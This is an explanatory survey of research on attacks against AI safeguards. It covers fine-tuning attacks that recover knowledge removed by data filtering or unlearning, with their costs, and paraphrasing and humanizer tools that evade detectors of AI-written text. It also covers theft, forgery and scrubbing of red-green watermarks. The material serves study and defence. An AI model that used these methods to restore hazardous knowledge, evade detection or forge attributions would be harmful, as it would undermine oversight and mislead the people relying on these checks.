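| Accuracy after 293 steps (%) | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to slow the attack | 61.5 | 42.7 |
| Strong filter, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
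| Strong filter, rescaled to speed up the attack | 69.3 | 54.0 |

On the training questions, rescaling removes the filtered model's disadvantage. But a model can memorise training questions, so the held-out column is the better measure of recovered knowledge. There the gap shrank from about 15 points to six, and with three seeds both figures are uncertain. The attack was also far shorter than the one O'Brien and colleagues ran. The result weakens their claim but doesn't break it, so "artifact" is too strong a word.

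Nothing had been removed from the slowed unfiltered model, yet it looked about as resistant to this fixed attack as the filtered one, so testing with a fixed attack can mislead evaluators. An attacker who knew about the rescaling could simply reverse it.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that no measure of the information left in a model can, by itself, guarantee slow relearning. In their example, the last layer gives the same output for every question, so the output contains no information about the answer, but the layers beneath it are intact. In one version, a single training step restores the ability. Real filtering leaves a milder form of this problem, because the general biology that remains makes the removed papers easier to learn.

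### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer whose model has already trained on unfiltered text would have to retrain from scratch to use filtering. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative based on distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models.

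In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues used Korean as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained two student models to copy the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both copied it almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. When fine-tuned on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the English-only model. Models that give nearly identical answers can therefore differ greatly in how easily an attacker can recover dangerous knowledge.

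In practice there is no clean teacher to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model instead. Its weights may still hold the unwanted knowledge, but its outputs don't show it, and a student starting from random weights learns only from those outputs. In an arithmetic test, the goal was a teacher that kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division. The best unlearning method left it with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, down from about 87% on both pairs. Students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The relearning attacks ran for 500 steps at ten learning rates, and the paper reported the attacker's best result at each point, which is a stricter test than an average.

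The student needs as many training steps as the original model did, which roughly doubles the training bill. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + α β N

θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random noise, while α sets the amount of damage and β the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. More damage makes relearning slower and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computation. It needs labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering has to classify all of it.

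Those results come from models with 100 million and 300 million weights. On Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion, UNDO did slow the relearning of WMDP knowledge. But α had to fall to 0.25, and even then the MMLU score dropped from 55% to 49%. At an α of 0.6, the score dropped to 25%, which is chance. Here UNDO balanced resistance and ability no better than older methods did. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used 300 million tokens against the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. That is plausible, but they didn't have the computing power to check it. They also ran all the attacks themselves.

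The same is true of two methods that change pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes SGTM, which steers what a model learns about a chosen subject into a set of weights that the developer can remove. Undoing it took as many fine-tuning steps as undoing strict filtering. *DETER* (2026) suppresses the subject throughout pretraining. In models of up to about a billion weights, this made medical knowledge slower to recover than filtering alone did, but on medical tasks its advantage over filtering single tokens had disappeared by the end of the longest attack.

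### What 10,000 steps cost

An attack of 10,000 steps is inexpensive. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors, but they don't make clear whether that covers one run or all four. If it covers one, a run takes 34 processor-hours, or $170 at $5 an hour, which is close to the $200 sometimes quoted for undoing the filter. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take the 17 hours to cover all four and estimate about $50 a run.

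The lower figure fits the arithmetic better. By O'Brien's accounting, training takes about 8.32 operations per weight per token. For 6.86 billion weights and 305 million tokens, that comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed the team measured during pretraining, one processor would finish in just under nine hours, for about $43.

Both figures are the cost of the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran. Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as roughly the number needed for full recovery, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as the number the models resisted. If the knowledge hadn't fully returned by then, full recovery would cost more, but probably not much more, since each step cost about half a cent and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more would add very little.

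Steps are therefore a poor measure of protection, because the cost of a step depends on the size of the model and on how many tokens the attacker puts in each batch. TAR's designers claim resistance to 500 steps, a twentieth of the figure for filtering. At half a cent a step, the difference is less than $50. Training one of the filtered models from scratch took about 15,600 processor-hours, and undoing the filter took the attacker roughly 1/1,800 of that.

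O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the main obstacle for an attacker. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars. But much of WMDP's budget went to expert-written questions, and their own attack used only its papers, which came from the published literature. Collecting actually hazardous material could be much harder, and they leave open how much effort it would take.

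### Larger models

O'Brien and colleagues tested only one model size. Filtering might be harder to undo in a larger model because each training step takes more compute, or easier because the model learns more from each example.

The evidence on data filtering conflicts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested the filtering of medical knowledge in models with up to 1.8 billion weights. As models grew, an attacker needed less fine-tuning relative to the original training. At the largest size, undoing document filtering, as used in Deep Ignorance, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents raised that to 13 times.

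Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the removed data to try to restore the missing ability. Recovery took between 0.29 and 0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations for the model with 150 million weights, and between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ for the one with 3 billion. A twentyfold increase in size multiplied the computation by 32 to 83. Even so, the most expensive recovery cost no more than $79.

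If language models behaved the same way, a cost of $50 at 7 billion weights would grow to perhaps $1,500 at 70 billion. If cost rose only in proportion to size, it would be about $500. Both figures are rough extrapolations, the first from proteins to text, and both assume the attacker already has suitable data.

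## Detectors of AI-written text and the paraphrasing attack

Getting past a detector of AI-written text can take much less skill and hardware than removing a safeguard from an open-weight model, because the attacker needs only the text and a way to reword it. Some detectors look for a watermark. Others try to recognise AI-written text without one, which would let them cover every model. In 2023 academics and companies claimed high accuracy for detectors that need no watermark. Outsiders soon found that rewording the text, and sometimes just requiring a low false positive rate, removed most of that accuracy.

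### Classifiers and probability tests

Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. In 2019 OpenAI released one for its GPT-2 model, which it made by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a smaller language model. In 2023 it put another on the web, trained on text from 34 language models and on human writing from Wikipedia, other websites and OpenAI's own collection. A classifier usually does best on the topics and models in its training data, so its maker has to keep retraining it as new models appear.

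A probability test needs no labelled examples. A language model can assign a probability to any text, and a passage that the model wrote itself tends to get a high one. The simplest test flags a passage if its average probability per token is above some threshold. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, found a better signal by comparing a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Their method deletes short spans until 15% of the words are gone and has another model, T5, fill the gaps. It makes up to 100 such copies and computes

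d(x) = log p(x) − mean of log p(x̃)

DetectGPT computes d, the log probability of a passage x minus the average log probability of altered copies x̃, using the probabilities p assigned by the model suspected of writing it. A model tends to generate wording that has a high probability under p, so most changes to its own text lower the probability. Changes to human writing can move it either way. If a machine-written passage has a log probability of −200 and its altered copies average −215, d is 15. If a human passage scores −260 and its copies average −261, d is only 1. DetectGPT divides d by the spread of the copies' scores and flags the passage if the result is high enough.

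The method works best with the probabilities from the model that wrote the passage. Most companies offered these to customers at the time, but OpenAI didn't for ChatGPT. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaced the slow rewriting step with a check of how each token compares with others the model might have produced instead.

### What the accuracy figures left out

Mitchell and colleagues reported their results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of AI-written texts a detector catches against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On news articles by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, DetectGPT reached 0.95,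 compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind.

A detector can have a high AUROC mostly because it does well at thresholds that flag too many human texts to be usable. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) therefore compared detection rates at a fixed 1% false positive rate in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They think even 1% is probably too high in practice.

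Several detectors did badly under this rule even on text that had not been paraphrased. DetectGPT caught 70.3% of passages by GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, but only 14.3% of those by the larger OPT-13B. It caught none of the Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3.5, so Krishna and colleagues reported DetectGPT's results for that model at a false positive rate of 20%. OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught 30.0% of the same passages, which came from OpenAI's own model. Krishna and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

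### One round of paraphrasing

Krishna and colleagues, who worked partly at Google, then tested what happens when an attacker rewords the text with a second model. They fine-tuned T5 on 6.3 million pairs of matching passages to build DIPPER, a paraphraser with 11 billion weights. The pairs came from novels with more than one English translation, because two translators express the same paragraph in different words and sometimes in a different order. DIPPER can rewrite several sentences together, taking the surrounding text into account, and users can choose how much to change the wording and the order.

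The attacker in these experiments was weak because they produced only one paraphrase of each passage and never saw the detector's output. The table shows the results for Wikipedia-style passages of about 300 tokens, with DIPPER at its strongest setting.

| Passages caught at a 1% false positive rate (%) | GPT2-XL, original | GPT2-XL, paraphrased | OPT-13B, original | OPT-13B, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
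| DetectGPT | 70.3 | 4.6 | 14.3 | 0.3 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 21.6 | 14.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 13.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 1.0 |

A watermark held up better than any of these detectors, though the paraphrases cut its detection rate by nearly half. By an automatic measure of similarity, 88% to 99% of the paraphrases, depending on the settings and the model, were as close in meaning to the original as typical pairs of human translations are to each other.

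The paraphrasing attack doesn't strictly refute DetectGPT's claim, which concerns text taken directly from a known model. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that paraphrasing evades detection and left the problem for future work. But a student can paraphrase a machine-written essay before handing it in, so the narrower claim is of little help to a teacher.

### Searching a record of past outputs

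Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence that does not rely on style. The company that runs a model stores everything the model writes. To check a text, it searches the store for the closest match and reports the text as AI-written if the match is close enough. A paraphrase keeps the meaning and many of the important words, so it should still resemble the stored original.

On answers to questions, this retrieval detector caught 96.2% of GPT-3.5 passages after the strongest paraphrasing, again at a 1% false positive rate. The next best method, OpenAI's classifier, caught 38.1%. Searching the store by shared words worked better than searching it by meaning. The store held only 3,000 passages in that test, but with 15 million the detector still caught 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the style of books and 80.4% in the style of Wikipedia. It needed texts of about 50 tokens or more, and caught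 less than a quarter of those cut to 20.

The Wikipedia figure was 90.0% with a store of one million, so accuracy declines as the store grows. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT was receiving two billion visits a month. Storing one answer per visit would fill a store 130 times as large as their biggest in a month. They suggest letting a teacher limit the search to the weeks when an assignment was open. A company can search only its own records, so the method can't detect text that people generate privately with open-weight models. The service could also leak private information, because its answer to each query depends on what other customers have generated.

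Krishna and colleagues had also considered an attacker who paraphrases the paraphrase, but expected the meaning to drift too far. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), applying DIPPER up to five times in a row to news-style passages by a small model, OPT-1.3B. The retrieval detector still caught almost all of the passages after one round, but its accuracy fell below about 60% after five. The store contained only 1,000 AI passages, which should have made the search easy. Sadasivan and colleagues report no false positive rate for this result, so it isn't strictly comparable with Krishna's figures.

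A paraphrasing attack is of little use if the text no longer makes its point. Sadasivan and colleagues asked paid raters to compare paraphrases of 20 passages by a larger model with the originals, on a scale of 1 to 5. After the fifth round of paraphrasing, 61% of the ratings for preserved content were 4 or 5, down from 70% after the first. A content rating of 4 allows differences in minor factual details. For grammar, 89% of the ratings after the fifth round were 4 or 5. Another model answered questions about the paraphrased passages correctly 95.5% of the time, compared with 97% for the originals. The text also became less fluent, and its perplexity rose from 5.2 to 8.7. Krishna and colleagues were right to expect drift, but it was small enough that an attacker willing to correct a few sentences by hand could accept it.

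Retrieval also lets someone frame an innocent person. A malicious teacher could ask the model to paraphrase a student's essay. The paraphrase would go into the store, and a later search would match the student's essay to it. Sadasivan and colleagues report that this worked every time. Spoofing, the similar attack on watermarks, needs more effort.

Trained classifiers withstood paraphrasing better than probability tests did. After one light paraphrase, DetectGPT's AUROC on text by a GPT-2 model fell from 0.965 to 0.598, while OpenAI's older classifier still caught about 92% of the passages at a 1% false positive rate. The classifier's detection rate fell to 80% when the attacker could submit ten paraphrases of each passage to it and keep the one it rated most human. Sadasivan and colleagues suspect the classifiers had an advantage because their training data resembled the human texts in the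 test.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector, including ones nobody has built. It depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and AI writing. Let H(s) be the probability that a human writes the text s, and M(s) the probability that the model writes it. Then

TV = ½ Σ |M(s) − H(s)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. If there were only three texts, with human probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and model probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, TV would be half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.1. TV is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when no text could come from both.

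TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that M and H give to the same group of texts. A detector flags a group of texts. Its detection rate is the group's probability under M, and its false positive rate is the group's probability under H, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of AI texts.

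The same rule limits the AUROC. On the plot, the highest possible curve starts at TV, rises in a straight line and reaches 1 when the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. The area below it is therefore 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which gives the published bound:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

For a TV of 0.1, this is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, not much better than guessing. A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

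Nobody can measure the total variation distance between human and AI text for real writing, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that it shrinks as models get better at imitating people. Their evidence comes from an artificial language with a tiny vocabulary and from four sizes of GPT-2, whose output they compared with web text. To make the second calculation possible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and replaced each token with its group. The estimated distance fell as the models grew. But merging tokens can only reduce the distance, so the estimates don't show that the true distance is small.

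Mitchell and colleagues objected that DetectGPT's AUROC remained high even for the largest public models, and that training methods such as learning from human feedback may weaken any link between a model's ability and how closely its text resembles human writing. Their own results only partly support the first point, since DetectGPT's AUROC on Wikipedia passages fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX.

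Krishna and colleagues replied that the bound doesn't apply to retrieval, which relies on a record of what the model wrote. That is right for unaltered text. With that record, the company only has to recognise texts on a known list, and a human is very unlikely to write any of them by chance, so the relevant total variation distance (TV) is close to 1. A paraphrased text is no longer on the list, and each round of paraphrasing moves it further from the recorded original.

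### The reply from larger samples

Another group at the University of Maryland, where most of Sadasivan's team worked, gave a more general answer. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that a small distance between single samples becomes a large one over many. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, the distance between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as their number grows. The number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of ε grows in proportion to

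(1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

where δ is the TV for a single sample. Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of samples needed, but any difference, however small, is eventually enough.

For example, suppose a phrase appears in 55% of a model's sentences and 45% of human ones, and the writing is otherwise the same. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is 0.1. A detector that counts the phrase over 100 independent sentences has an AUROC of about 0.92, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches only about 38% of AI texts. With 300 sentences, it catches about 87%.

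Chakraborty and colleagues raised a simple classifier's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97 by giving it two independent passages at a time. Longer texts also raised the AUROC of existing detectors from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Paraphrasing with a small public model lowered AUROC by roughly 15 points, but detection still improved with length. None of these figures is a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, so they don't show how many people such a detector would wrongly accuse.

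Both theorems are correct, and they don't contradict each other. Sadasivan's bound concerns a single text of any given length, while Chakraborty's result describes how the distance grows with more text. The disagreement is about which situation is typical. A social media account that may be a bot can provide thousands of posts, but a student hands in one essay, and its sentences depend on one another. Chakraborty and colleagues extend the proof to dependent sentences, though detection then requires more samples. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, also contrasts bots with essays, and adds that in the worst case a whole class might write much like the machine. The theorems describe the best possible detector, which uses the exact probability of every text under both distributions. Real detectors don't have these probabilities,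 especially after an attacker has run the text through their own paraphraser.

### RAID and the commercial detectors

By 2024 many detector makers claimed an accuracy of 99% or more, usually on data they had chosen. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a shared benchmark, *RAID*, to compare detectors. They worked at four universities, not at companies that sell detectors. RAID contains over six million texts by 11 models in eight genres, with 11 simple attacks that require no knowledge of the detector. The researchers tested 12 detectors, four of them commercial, and set each one's threshold to flag 5% of human texts. The table gives the results for two commercial detectors, Originality and GPTZero, and two free ones, Binoculars and RADAR. Binoculars is a probability test, and RADAR is a classifier trained against a paraphraser.

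| AI texts caught at a 5% false positive rate (%) | No attack | DIPPER paraphrase | Some words replaced by synonyms | Some letters replaced by lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 9.3 |
| Binoculars | 79.6 | 80.3 | 43.5 | 37.7 |
| RADAR | 70.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 | 59.3 |
| GPTZero | 66.5 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 |

One pass through DIPPER barely affected these four, and it improved Originality's detection. The looser false positive rate explains part of the difference from Krishna's results, and the detectors were also newer. Dugan and colleagues suggest that some rewriting models also make a text more like the examples a detector was trained on. But each detector had a different weakness, so an attacker who knows which one they face can choose an attack that exploits it.

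Some failures occurred without any attack. GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts but only 28.9% of those from a Mistral model without chat training. A common setting that discourages repetition in generated text lowered detection accuracy by up to 38 points. ZeroGPT, another commercial detector, had a false positive rate of at least 16.9% at every threshold. Dugan and colleagues oppose using detectors to discipline anyone until testing improves. They also expect makers to tune their products to RAID, so they withhold the labels for a tenth of the benchmark and list separately any detector whose maker reports training on RAID.

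### Humanizers

RAID's models are old now, and paraphrasing has become a commercial service. Tools called *humanizers* rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. *Triospect* (2026), a paper on a new detection method, lists 16 of them.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*) tested the paraphrasing tool Undetectable AI against two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. The researchers are at the University of Notre Dame, though Pangram gave them access to its detector. They took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each, two by improving the existing abstract and one by writing a new abstract from the article. Of the original abstracts, 306 date from 2013 to 2015, before anyone could have used a chatbot to write them,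 so any flag on those originals is a false positive. The table gives the results for that group, using a threshold of 0.5 on each detector's score.

| Abstracts flagged, 2013–2015 (%) | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Polished by AI from the abstract alone | 64.4 | 37.6 |
| New, written by AI from the article | 97.4 | 84.3 |
| All three AI versions, after the humanizer | 1.5 | 4.0 |

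Pangram's result on unaltered machine writing is far better than anything available in 2023. It also had no false positives in 306 texts, which is good, though the true rate could be as high as about 1%. One pass through a humanizer removed nearly all of its ability to detect machine writing. As a result, an author who polishes their own abstract with AI is much more likely to be flagged than one who has AI write it and then uses a humanizer. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because the polishing instructions were to make the prose sound more human, not just to correct its grammar. Karr and colleagues tried only one humanizer and didn't check whether its output still made sense.

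Karr and colleagues also found that Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero 8.9%. Many of those authors may have used AI, so these aren't necessarily mistakes. But Pangram flagged 26.6% of theology abstracts and only 2.1% of chemistry ones, and the scores rose with the share of long and academic words. They also cite earlier studies from outside the industry that found substantial errors, both false positives and false negatives, including Dik and Erdem's 2025 test of GPTZero on essays.

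Humanizers vary as much as detectors do. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), a different team from SEAM's, examined 11 commercial humanizers using outputs and detector scores from a public leaderboard. The estimated probability that a human had written the text, averaged over seven commercial detectors, ranged from 0.13 to 0.96 across the humanizers. Undetectable AI, which had beaten both detectors in the Notre Dame test, scored lowest. The two tests used different texts and mostly different detectors, and the tool may have changed between them. One successful test of a humanizer or a detector is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform elsewhere.

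Wang and colleagues also checked whether the tools preserved facts. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number, a name or a quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. Many of the altered quotations were only sample phrases, but even excluding quotations, 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or a name in at least 20% of documents. Each tool was tested on only 20 documents, and AI systems, not people, checked the accuracy of the counting program. The leaderboard's own measure of meaning, like the automatic one Krishna and colleagues used, can miss a wrong date in an otherwise faithful paraphrase.

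Wang and colleagues ran free detectors on passages from US government agencies, setting each threshold to flag 5% of the human originals. Binoculars caught 8% of the versions rewritten by an open-weight humanizer, Fast-DetectGPT 20% and RADAR 5%. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which are both probability tests, had AUROCs below 0.4 on AI drafts by two 2026 models before any humanizing, so they tended to rate the human originals as more machine-like than the drafts. This is a hard case because the drafts were rewrites of human texts in a deliberately stilted style. Wang and colleagues cite the ARB benchmark, where, at a 1% false positive rate, the same two tests caught 91% to 94% of text a model wrote from scratch but only 15% to 31% of human text a model reworded.

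The best result came from Jev, a general-purpose model not trained for this task. When asked only who had written each passage, it detected 57% of the humanized versions at a 5% false-positive rate. The threshold for that rate came from the same human texts used in the test, which a real user wouldn't have. At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev classified 24% of the human originals as AI-written.

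## Red-green text watermarks: theft, forgery and removal

A company that runs a language model controls how the model picks words, so it can leave a pattern in the text and look for that pattern later to tell whether its model wrote it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known way to do this, usually called a red-green watermark, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. They claimed that nobody could remove the watermark without changing a significant fraction of the text, and that human writing would almost never set off the detector. Outsiders have since attacked the first claim and shown that a stranger can forge the watermark.

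### Green words and red words

To choose each word (strictly, each token), a language model scores every word in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Just before that conversion, the scheme hashes the preceding word together with a secret key, which produces a random-looking number that is always the same for the same word and key. That number determines which words are green at this position, and the rest are red. The green words make up a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, such as a quarter or a half. The model then adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green word.

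Setting δ to 2 multiplies a green word's probability relative to a red word's by about 7.4 (e²). Suppose the model would describe the weather as "sunny" 40% of the time, "cold" 30%, "warm" 20% and "odd" 10%, and that "cold" and "odd" are green. The boost raises "cold" to 62% and "odd" to 21%, so the model picks a green word 83% of the time instead of 40%. The boost does little where only one word fits. If "Obama" follows "Barack" 99% of the time and happens to be red, its probability is still about 93%. The watermark therefore hardly distorts fixed phrases, but it also can't mark them.

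The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the green list at each position, counts the green words and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where G is the number of green words and T the length of the text. A writer who doesn't know the lists should use about γT green words, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the text exceeds that. For 200 words with γ at 0.25, the expected number is 50 and the standard deviation is 6.1. A watermarked text with 90 green words scores 6.5. If someone rewrites it and only 60 green words remain, it scores 1.6.

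Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at a score of 4, which requires 75 green words in this example. Unwatermarked text should reach that score about 3 times in 100,000. The rewritten text scores 1.6 and would pass as human, since about one in twenty human texts scores that high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warn that a text that keeps repeating one phrase could have many green words by chance, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

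They tested the scheme on about 500 continuations of news articles, each about 200 tokens long, written by the small model OPT-1.3B. With γ at 0.25 and δ at 2, the detector caught 99.4% of them and flagged none of the human originals. The passages it missed were mostly ones that the model had memorised or that followed a template.

### How much editing the watermark should survive

The designers assumed an attacker who can use the watermarked model and some much weaker public models, and who wants text about as good as the watermarked model's. Their main robustness argument concerns a simple version of the scheme, in which half the vocabulary is green and the model never uses red words. If an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 words in a 1,000-word text, each change can turn both that word and the next one red, because each word's list depends on the word before it. At most 400 words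 turn red, so at least 600 stay green, which still gives a z of at least 6.3. Even this unusually well-informed attacker would have to change about a quarter of the words to remove the watermark.

The practical version, which only favours green words, clears the detection threshold by a smaller margin. With half the vocabulary green, its 200-token texts averaged about 160 green tokens, and 128 are enough for detection. By a rough calculation, an attacker who doesn't know the lists would have to replace about 60 of the 200 tokens at random to avoid detection. This is consistent with the designers' own experiment, in which another language model, T5, replaced words at random positions. Replacing 10% of them lowered the detector's AUROC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% weakened the watermark much more, but it also tripled the perplexity of the text.

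Their threat model included automatic paraphrasing, which they argued would lower the quality of the attacker's text. They reasoned that an attacker with a model as strong as the watermarked one could use it to write the text directly, so a paraphraser would have to be weaker. They did not account for rewording a text being easier than writing one.

### Stealing the rules

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also foresaw that an attacker might work out the lists. They estimated that recovering all of them would require testing V^(1+h) tokens on the detector, where V is the vocabulary size and h is the number of preceding tokens that determine the list. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and an h of 1, that is 2.5 billion tokens. They thought an attacker could conceivably discover many of the lists when h is 1, but not when h is much larger.

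*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, ETH Zurich, 2024) showed that an approximate table of which words are green after which others is enough. The attacker knows which scheme the company uses but not its key, and can query the watermarked model but not the detector. The attacker gives the same prompts to an ordinary open-weight model and compares the two sets of answers. If, for example, the watermarked model writes "large" after "very" 9% of the time and the ordinary model 3%, then "large" is probably green after "very". The two models may also just differ in word choice, but Jovanović and colleagues found that the choice of comparison model mattered little.

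The attack used 30,000 answers of at most 800 tokens each, or no more than 24 million tokens in total. That is about 1% of the tokens needed for the complete table. The answers would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. The first 10,000 produced most of the attack's success.

The attacker then uses the estimated lists to steer a second model. Steering an open-weight chat model towards words that are probably green forges the watermark, and steering a paraphraser away from them scrubs it. Jovanović and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 rated its quality at least 6.5 out of 10. They counted a scrubbed text only if the same detector did not flag it and an automatic measure showed that it kept the original's meaning.

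The main target was SelfHash, the variant that the red-green scheme's designers had recommended and that other researchers had considered safe from spoofing. SelfHash sets the green list using the candidate word and one more word, chosen by hash value from the candidate and the three words before it. The attacker doesn't know which word was chosen but can often infer it, because patterns that involve only that word appear far more often than complete four-word sequences. This inference raised the share of successful forgeries from less than half to about 80%.

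The forgeries could also be harmful. The open-weight model that the attackers steered refused only 4% of a set of dangerous requests, while one of the watermarked models refused all of them. An attacker could therefore produce text that the company's model would refuse to write, and the company's detector would attribute it to that model.

The paper claims a success rate of over 80% for scrubbing, while MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* gives 85%. The two figures are compatible because the average is 82% for SelfHash and about 85% over all four schemes in the paper's comparison.

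For the original one-word scheme, this result confirms a weakness its designers had acknowledged and shows that it is cheap to exploit. Sadasivan and colleagues had already forged that version by hand in 2023, after counting pairs of common words. For SelfHash, the result is an independent break. The attacker had only the access any customer would have. Jovanović and colleagues also report successful forgeries when the company uses several keys, a defence that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had suggested. The watermarked models in these tests had only 7 and 13 billion weights, and in 2024 Jovanović's team knew of no company that had deployed a text watermark.

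### Why the length of the context matters

The number of preceding words used to choose the green list affects both attacks, in opposite directions. If no preceding words are used, the whole text has one green list, and an attacker learns it quickly. With one preceding word and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 lists. With three words in any order, there are about 20 trillion combinations, most of which the attacker will never have seen.

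A longer context also makes the watermark more fragile, because changing one word scrambles the lists for the words that depend on it. If a paraphraser replaces a random fifth of the words, 20% of positions lose their signal with no context, 36% with one preceding word, and 59% with three.

The table shows this in the ETH results for Llama-2-7B's answers to writing prompts. DIPPER is the paraphraser that Krishna and colleagues built. The texts for scrubbing averaged over 1,000 tokens.

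| Scheme | Words that set the list | Forgeries that succeed (%) | Scrubbed by DIPPER alone (%) | Scrubbed by DIPPER with stolen rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | 79 | 11 | 94 |
| Original soft scheme | the preceding word | 82 | 26 | 85 |
| SelfHash | the candidate and one of four | 81 | 2 | 90 |
| Sum | the three preceding words | 54 | 79 | 98 |

Sum was the hardest to forge, but ordinary paraphrasing removed it most of the time. Unigram and SelfHash withstood ordinary paraphrasing but were easy to forge. SelfHash had seemed to resist both forgery and paraphrasing, because it used three preceding words but depended on only one of them at a time.

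Jovanović and colleagues conclude that resistance to forgery and resistance to paraphrasing are not really at odds. That goes a little far, because Sum still does best against forgery and worst against plain paraphrasing. Their last column does show that a company gains little from the trade-off. If a scheme gives up protection against theft to resist paraphrasing, the thief uses the stolen rules to improve the paraphraser, and the scheme loses both protections.

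*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that removes watermarks more effectively than the ETH attack and uses fewer samples. The ETH attack combines its clues in fixed proportions. The newer attack considers every subset of the preceding words that might determine the list (eight subsets for three words) and picks the most promising one for each word it writes. With 10,000 watermarked answers from Llama-3-8B, it lowered the detector's AUROC on scrubbed red-green texts to about 0.4, versus 0.61 for the ETH attack and 0.80 for DIPPER alone. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to score scrubbed texts as less watermarked than ordinary ones.

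In the same tests, between 36% and 48% of the new method's forgeries passed a detector with a 1% false positive rate, compared with 6% to 19% of the ETH method's. The ETH team had reported about 80% against a stricter detector. The smaller sample can't explain much of that gap, since the ETH team's own results had nearly levelled off at 10,000 answers. The two papers used different watermark settings and models, and a team comparing its own method with an older one has little reason to tune the older one well. The new attack is probably better, but by how much is uncertain.

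### The impossibility argument

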